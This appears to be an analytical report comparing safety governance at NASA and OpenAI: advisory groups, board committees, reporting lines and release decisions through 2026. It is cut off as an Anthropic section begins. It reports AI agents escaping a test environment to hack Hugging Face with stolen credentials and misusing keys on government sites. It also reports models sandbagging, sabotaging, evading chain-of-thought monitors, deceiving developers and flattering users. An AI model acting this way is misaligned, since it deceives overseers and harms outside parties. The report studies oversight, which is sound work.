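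The advisory panel named four things that technical authority needs: assured independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel worried about resources and leaders' support because NASA was losing staff and changing leaders while relying more on commercial spacecraft. The panel also said fixed-price contracts had reduced NASA's ability to oversee the companies' engineering. An independent engineer can do little to apply a standard if the contract doesn't require the company to hand over the data.

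Three months later NASA made Amit Kshatriya, its associate administrator and most senior civil servant, chief engineer as well. NASA said this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". In the same reorganisation, the heads of the mission directorates began reporting directly to the administrator, Jared Isaacman, who said the reorganisation would "accelerate mission delivery". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) quotes a former NASA official, Scott Pace, who thought the changes looked reasonable and reflected past lessons.

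It is not clear that this arrangement merges the two lines of authority, because the people who run the missions do not work for the chief engineer and NASA still has a separate chief of safety and mission assurance. Combining the posts could help an engineer who objects to a launch, because the chief engineer now has more standing in the agency. But the field centres still report to Kshatriya, who shares responsibility for the agency's overall performance, including its schedule. The chief engineer's independence therefore depends partly on how Kshatriya balances the two jobs. The astronaut and engineer Christina Koch has been acting deputy chief engineer since 1 November 2026, filling a post left open by a retirement (NASA, 2026). She may take on some of the disputes that Kshatriya has no time for.

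## OpenAI's release decision before July 2026

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations, unlike the technical authority proposed for the Shuttle. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides. This division of powers stayed much the same from 2024 to mid-2026, but the leaders of the company's safety teams and the executives they reported to kept changing.

### One model through the chain

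OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some AI agents that only its staff use. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

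Evaluators first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests the model has reached a threshold. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

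If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a group that reviews many launches, but OpenAI is also asking the reviewers to weigh the disruption a delay would cause, which the people launching the model will already have stressed to them.

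The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes the final decision, even if it disagrees with the SAG, and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG taking part, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above Leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse those decisions. But a disagreement does not automatically go to the committee, and the framework does not require Altman to tell the directors before launch that he has rejected a recommendation. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so an evaluator could learn that Altman had rejected it. She could then raise a concern about how OpenAI had applied the framework,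 which is a broader ground than Anthropic's channel allows, since that channel covers suspected breaches. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but does not promise to publish the SAG's advice.

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership may renew. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some continuity. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation can be the decision of one person whose position depends on the executive receiving it. Under the Basel principles, by contrast, a bank's board should approve the choice of its chief risk officer.

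The SAG decides some things itself. It approves the company's accounts of how each kind of catastrophe could happen, and it rules on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. OpenAI may not release a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though Leadership makes the final decision on whether they do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

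### What the 2026 framework added

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for European purposes, which gives a second board a reason to look at each model, but OpenAI did not specify whether they could hold up a launch. The chief executive still decided whether to release a model.

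The text adds little on independence. OpenAI uses the word for outside evaluators and experts, whom it "may" consult. It does not require the SAG's members to come from outside research or product teams, or the safety staff to report to the board. More usefully, the company must document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The SAG's recommendations are supposed to inform this document. Anyone who later investigates a bad release should therefore find a written argument to check, though it may not record who disagreed.

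The new framework also sets a much lower bar for harm, at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may therefore have to answer a question in writing about more of its launches.

### The board's committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days earlier the company had dissolved Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, and at that stage it could only make recommendations to the full board.

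Altman was thus advising the board on how to oversee his own management's decisions. Pachocki's seat raised a similar problem because a chief scientist is responsible for building the models.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Together with the full board, the committee gained authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The announcement did not mention that Altman had left the committee. Morris (2024) reported his departure in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* and thought it was meant to address conflicts of interest, but OpenAI did not confirm the reason.

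OpenAI (2025) repeated in February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, that the committee could delay a release. This gives people who do not work for Altman real authority to stop one. Whether they can use it depends on what they hear and when. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it also has regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. That contact is probably more valuable than the briefings, because the leaders have their own decision to defend. The Basel Committee recommends that a bank's risk chief be able to meet directors without executives in the room, but OpenAI did not promise this for its safety staff.

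The committee reviewed o1, a model designed to reason through hard problems, but insiders and directors saw its launch differently. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, cited an unnamed source who said that Altman pushed for a quick release to impress investors and that the company overruled teams who thought o1 was not ready. Kolter and Nakasone replied that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". Both accounts may be largely true, since many of the objections were that the product was unfinished, though the source said that some staff also thought o1 was unsafe. OpenAI released o1 four days before it announced the reformed committee, so if the directors reviewed the model before launch, Altman was probably still a member at the time.

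### Who led safety, and for whom they worked

OpenAI has named several safety leaders in its announcements, but rarely the people they reported to. Much of the history comes from press reports, including those by Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*), Gizmodo, The Next Web (*OpenAI has folded safety into research again*) and The Information. In the table, "documented" means OpenAI published the fact itself, and "reported" means the fact comes from press accounts, some of which quote a spokesperson or a departing employee.

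| Dates | Team and leader | Reporting line | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 – May 2024 | Superalignment: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Unclear; Sutskever was himself chief scientist | Reported |
| May – August 2024 | Alignment science: John Schulman; remaining Superalignment staff move into research | Unclear for Schulman; research for the Superalignment staff | Schulman's title documented, the rest reported |
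| October 2023 – July 2024 | Preparedness: Aleksander Madry | Unclear | Title documented, removal reported |
| July 2024 – March 2025 | Preparedness: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Unclear | Reported; he announced his own exit |
| From spring 2025 | Preparedness work spread over several teams; Sandhini Agarwal chairs the SAG | OpenAI Leadership appoints the chair | Changes reported, appointment rule documented |
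| Until October 2024 | AGI Readiness: Miles Brundage | Unclear | Reported |
| Until February 2026 | Mission Alignment: Joshua Achiam | Unclear | Reported |
| Until 2024 | Safety Systems: Lilian Weng | Apparently Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Title documented, line reported |
| 2024 – July 2026 | Safety Systems: Johannes Heidecke | Apparently Altman, until March 2026 | Reported |

Superalignment and Preparedness dealt with extreme risks, while Safety Systems worked on the safety of the models OpenAI was releasing. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, so OpenAI again had someone in that role by May 2026.

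The reporting line for everyday safety work seems to have moved twice before the merger of July 2026. Murati oversaw the research and technical teams until she left in September 2024. Altman then told staff that he would oversee the technical side for the time being. The Information reported that in March 2026 he gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. For part of this period, OpenAI may therefore have had something like the side-by-side arrangement, in which safety and research meet only at the chief executive. The separation was incomplete, though, because when Mark Chen became chief research officer in March 2025, OpenAI gave him the task of pushing the frontier "in capability and safety" (*Leadership updates*, 2025).

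People disagreed about whether a separate safety team was worth having. After Superalignment closed, The Information reported that the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power. It also cited several AI safety experts who thought that separating the team from other researchers might have been the original mistake, because it set the two groups against each other. This is a common argument for having one boss, but it would be stronger if Superalignment had been given enough resources. According to Fortune's reporting, which Obsolete cites, the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and a team gains little from independence if it controls neither the models nor the computers.

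Turnover may have mattered as much as the organisation chart. Preparedness lost two heads in about nine months, and OpenAI announced neither change. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Another former employee, who had been senior, called Madry's removal especially alarming because he had been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Both were anonymous and had left the company, so they may not be typical. Still, OpenAI gives SAG members one-year terms, much shorter than the eight years Naval Reactors gives its director.

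### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images. The first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, was then in force. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) described the same basic process as in the 2025 version, in which the SAG recommends, company leaders decide and the board oversees them. OpenAI also said it would not release a model rated above "medium" for risk until safeguards had brought the rating back down to that level.

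The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date and that testers had squeezed the new catastrophic-risk tests into a week. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and she told them that the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which was due to open on 14 May.

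OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the Washington Post anonymously that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he also said of the experience, "Let's not do it again." He said he had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already checked. The team also held rehearsals, had human evaluators ready in several cities, and warned the SAG to expect little time to analyse the results.

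The fallback plan was sensible because the test results could still affect the outcome even though the date was fixed. But it could only deal with problems found before 13 May. Kahn and colleagues' source said that the team had preliminarily judged the model safe without finishing or verifying all its tests. Later, according to the source, a researcher found that GPT-4o might rate "high" for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds, and a high rating would have barred the release. OpenAI denied this, saying that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the original "medium" rating was right.

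OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model, rates persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three categories low, and confirms that the SAG reviewed the results. A single anonymous source is weak evidence that the rating was wrong. Still, a model this close to a boundary deserves a second review, and the schedule left little time for one.

OpenAI also told Axios that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, which it took as support for its assessment (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024). Wide use is good evidence against a common and obvious danger, but much weaker evidence about persuasion, because people persuaded by a chatbot may never notice.

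The schedule limited how long the SAG had to review the evaluations before the launch decision, but none of these accounts describes the group advising against the launch and being overruled. An outsider who later read only the formal record would find that the SAG had reviewed the evaluations and that the company had followed its process.

The reporting line does not explain the episode well either. Murati ran the technical teams and presented GPT-4o at its launch, so the safety staff were asking the executive responsible for delivery to delay her own product. But she had delayed releases before when safety staff needed more time, over the objections of commercial teams. The difference in May was Google's timetable. A head of safety who did not report to Murati could have taken the request to Altman, though he was among the leaders eager to release products.

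OpenAI promised more testing time before major launches. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing from months to days, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair". That month OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, so a result like the disputed one would no longer count towards a threshold that can block a launch. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. The 2026 framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

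### The update that flattered users

Nine days after publishing the 2025 framework, OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

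Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial, called an A/B test, seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while but had not built a test for it into the release process. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong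 call".

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could measure user approval but not a tester's unease, and it acted on what it could measure, an imbalance similar to the one Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula describes. The account does not identify who made the decision or whom the testers worked for, so it cannot show whether a different reporting line would have helped, but there are reasons to doubt that it would have. The testers were experienced model designers, much closer to the first line than to the second, and they noticed something that the formal tests had missed but lacked the authority to hold the launch.

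An independent safety team might well have approved the update too. OpenAI's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The *Preparedness Framework* covers a routine update only if it might bring dangerous new capabilities, and flattery is not one. OpenAI's explanation also does not mention the SAG, so the process for stopping a dangerous release probably did not apply. Similarly, an independent certifier working from the existing rules could have passed Boeing's 737 MAX.

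OpenAI responded by committing to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely or user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give its testers' impressions more weight. These rules address the mistake, but they do not specify who may invoke them or give an overruled tester anyone else to appeal to.

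Recovery was quick because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could replace it for everyone at once. It could not do the same with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the company postponed an open-weight model to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas. Leaders who control the release date can evidently choose to wait, but the delay alone does not show whether the SAG, the board's committee or Altman insisted on it.

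## OpenAI puts safety under research, July 2026 onward

In early July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that his announcement followed a reorganisation. In a memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese. She was already a vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of making AI models behave as their developers intend, and her title became vice president of research and safety.

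### The new chart

Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Jain's predecessor, Heidecke, had apparently reported to Altman, the chief executive, until March. Jain now reported to Altman through at least two executives, both responsible for research.

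Chen's organisation builds the models, so safety review and model development now both come under Glaese. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is responsible for selling the models. He was already running the product teams, and Zeff reported that he also took over sales strategy in the week Heidecke's exit became known. A source told Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* that by August Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

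The *Preparedness Framework* still gave Altman or his delegate the power to order a launch. It is not known whether he delegated it for any of the models released that year. Safety at OpenAI therefore shares a reporting line with model building, but only partly with launches. An evaluator who objects to a launch date set by the product teams has some protection because she does not work for Brockman. But the test results that reach the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) now come from the organisation that trained the model, and a bad result reflects on its own work.

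The SAG may have changed chairs at the same time. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who became its chair in the 2025 reorganisation, left OpenAI in July, but it is unclear whether she was still chair then.

### Chen's reasons

Chen told staff that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter as a result, and that safety work had never been harder to coordinate. In a statement to Zeff, he said he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

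OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about three weeks later. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Evaluators who needed a month for each model and waited until training ended would never catch up, so they would have to begin testing during training.

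The same release schedule is also a reason to keep the reviewers separate. With so little time between models, evaluators will often find a fault so late that delay is the only remedy, and a reviewer then most needs a boss whose own schedule won't slip. The Next Web reported that critics think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

Chen and the critics could both be right, because Chen is arguing about what reviewers know and the critics about whether they can act on it. OpenAI could have tried to get both benefits by seating its evaluators with the research teams and letting someone outside research decide their pay and promotion, as Naval Reactors does with its shipyard representatives. Chen's plan seated them there but moved their reporting line into research too.

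### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and included an OpenAI spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

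The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over the work subject by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is over whether these people still form a team. The spokesperson named Jain but no head of Preparedness, a post that appears in the governance framework OpenAI published in May.

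The three subjects match the three catastrophic risks that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, so someone is responsible for each. It is less clear who looks for dangers that combine several subjects. For example, a cybersecurity specialist can measure how well a model hacks, while an alignment researcher studies whether it would hack without permission. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it. If so, much depends on how much time she can spare from the everyday safety of models already on sale.

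### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI faced a danger of this combined kind that July. It disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents were searching for information that would help them finish a task. The task was part of a test of hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI later deactivated.

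No release was under way when the attack happened, so a reviewer with a veto over releases would have had nothing to block. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The danger arose on research computers, and the people who could make those computers safe worked in research and security. This is a better argument for Chen's org chart than the ones in his memo. It also means that the safety teams now report to the part of the company where the failure occurred.

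OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume in stages. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

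The company also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and had not watched every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research receive an alert. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

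Under that rule, anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. A junior evaluator also doesn't have to argue for a pause with her boss's boss. The rule's weakness is that the researchers who receive the alert may be the ones whose work would stop.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The merger may have made it easier to set aside that much, because a research chief who controls the computers can reassign them without negotiating with another department. Embarrassment over the attack could explain the decision just as well.

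### Astra reaches the "Critical" threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. No OpenAI model had received that rating before. As the company explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

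The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The framework predates the new reporting line, so the new line deserves little credit for the rule. Somebody still had to judge that the rule applied, and applying it set back the research schedule. OpenAI cited test results and expert assessments but did not say who made the judgement.

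*Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

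In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had restarted its large training run four days before the announcement. Glaese was among those who presented the rating to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so an executive who shared responsibility for building the model was also explaining how dangerous it was.

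OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed it and asked for no changes. The review was voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or refuse the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

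OpenAI's staff monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, the company disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. A review team that existed only to help sell the product would have had little reason to publish these findings. OpenAI launched the model anyway, arguing that Astra was better behaved overall than its predecessor.

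An outside test soon cast doubt on part of that argument. OpenAI had modelled its own tests on the Hugging Face incident. They gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026) describes the findings in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* and adds that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

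The two sets of tests differed, so both results could be accurate. But the institute's findings suggest that OpenAI's reviewers viewed Astra's behaviour too favourably when they approved it. A separate safety department using the same traps would probably have made the same mistake.

### A new director on the safety committee

In September, soon after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a non-profit that works on alignment, and has since evaluated AI models for the US government. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he had warned that AI could soon bring an irreversible loss of human control and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not reducing this risk to an acceptable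 level.

Jordan News reports that the committee has "final authority" over releases, but OpenAI says only that the committee and the full board can delay a release. Christiano is a voting member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation controls. He also kept his government post, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.

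Christiano's appointment matters more because of the July merger. When safety staff report to research, the board's committee is the main place where someone outside that chain can question their results. He has done safety research himself, so he should know which tests to ask for. It is not known whether the committee took part in the decisions OpenAI made later that month.

### The September pause and the withheld model

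On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys and used them to gather data, though all of it was public. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Within hours the company paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

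The following Monday, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Jain said in a statement quoted in AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. AP called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal reported a cancellation. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenAI dropped the October launch but planned to build later versions from the same underlying model. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, but it is not known who approved that release.

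This decision reflects better on the merged reporting line than any other since July. OpenAI acted on tests of the model itself, and there is no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra had attacked anyone outside the company. The timing was awkward because the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, leaving the company with one model fewer to show, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The safety chief, who works under two research executives, publicly explained why OpenAI's newest model was not good enough, though this does not mean that she made the decision.

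### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers responded with an open letter on 8 October, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied publicly the next day. It also sent staff a memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

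The company said it dismissed the three because an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Chan notes that the company gave no further detail.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three each described what they had done. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said separately that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they were at the time.

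Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with directors and senior executives. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to revoke it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

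Only one side has given details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep quiet, and a researcher's concern for safety does not entitle them to share anything they like. The letter does not criticise the July merger, and neither side has named the executive who decided on the dismissals. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about the reporting line.

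They are more relevant to what other reviewers will dare to do. Korbak had investigated why models like Astra were becoming harder to monitor, the kind of problem a safety team exists to find. If his former colleagues believe that OpenAI punished conduct it had accepted a month earlier, they have a reason to talk less to outside experts, even if OpenAI was right about the facts. The three asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's September promise of lasting access for independent evaluators.

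The evidence that staff have become afraid comes from the letter itself. OpenAI's employees also seem to have been able to speak up before the dismissals. The letter mentions a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI, signed by 394 of them, and researchers' objections had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. But the three wrote to the SSC and the SAG after losing their jobs. Even a bank that followed the Basel principles could have dismissed three researchers without asking its directors, because the protection they give a chief risk officer does not cover the staff below.

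### What the pauses show about the merger

OpenAI's decisions since July show that a safety team inside research can stop some things, which answers the simplest objection to the new reporting structure. They are weaker evidence about whether review improved, because most of them followed a public embarrassment.

| Decision | What had just happened | Who explained it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
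| Two-week training pause, summer | The Hugging Face incident | Unsigned company post | Not named |
| Slower work on Astra, 7 August | Internal tests, weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Unsigned company post | Not named |
| Second training pause, late September | Disclosure, hours earlier, of agents' conduct on government sites | Company statement | Not named |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Poor alignment tests, three days after that disclosure | Saachi Jain | Not named |

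OpenAI was also under unusual pressure from outside. The Next Web reported in July that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, though their questions were mainly about advertising, user data and internal policies. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, so launching a model that had failed his own company's tests would have been awkward. Brockman was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. Not all of the pressure favoured caution. Jackson notes that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

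Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that the merger improved review, and that an improved review would have had a 90% chance of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. If an unimproved review would have had a 75% chance of withholding it in a month of public alarm, OpenAI's decision to hold the model back should raise the observer's confidence to 90 / (90 + 75), or about 55%. If the month had been quiet and an unimproved review had only a 30% chance of withholding the model, the same decision would have raised the observer's confidence to 75%.

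OpenAI had also delayed releases under earlier reporting structures, during Murati's tenure and again in 2025, so the merger did not create its willingness to wait.

A fairer test is whether safety staff now influence models earlier, as Chen promised. OpenAI reports that its alignment work on Astra ran from choosing the training data to grading the model's behaviour, which is the sort of influence he had in mind. But the company described this as the result of several long-running projects, and Astra came out only two months after the memo, so much of the work must have begun before the reorganisation. More recently, OpenAI began requiring models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use them. This check comes well before launch and might have been harder to impose if safety had stayed outside research. GPT-6.1 Astra fits Chen's promise less well, because OpenAI stopped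 it only weeks before its planned release.

The critics' most plausible worry is that a research executive who wants to ship will accept a doubtful safety result, or keep asking for more analysis until the objection fades. She probably would not overrule the safety team in a glaring case while reporters and attorneys general are watching. The quieter kind of pressure is also the hardest to check, because it would produce no announcement and the evaluators involved might not think they had given in. An outsider would need the SAG's recommendations, which OpenAI need not publish, and a record of when staff first raised each concern.

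## Anthropic: a research executive as Responsible Scaling Officer

OpenAI's safety staff have an advisory role and report to research executives. Anthropic has combined the safety and research roles more completely. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve the company's risk reports and release decisions, and the two people known to have held the post were both senior technical executives at the time.

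### What the RSO does

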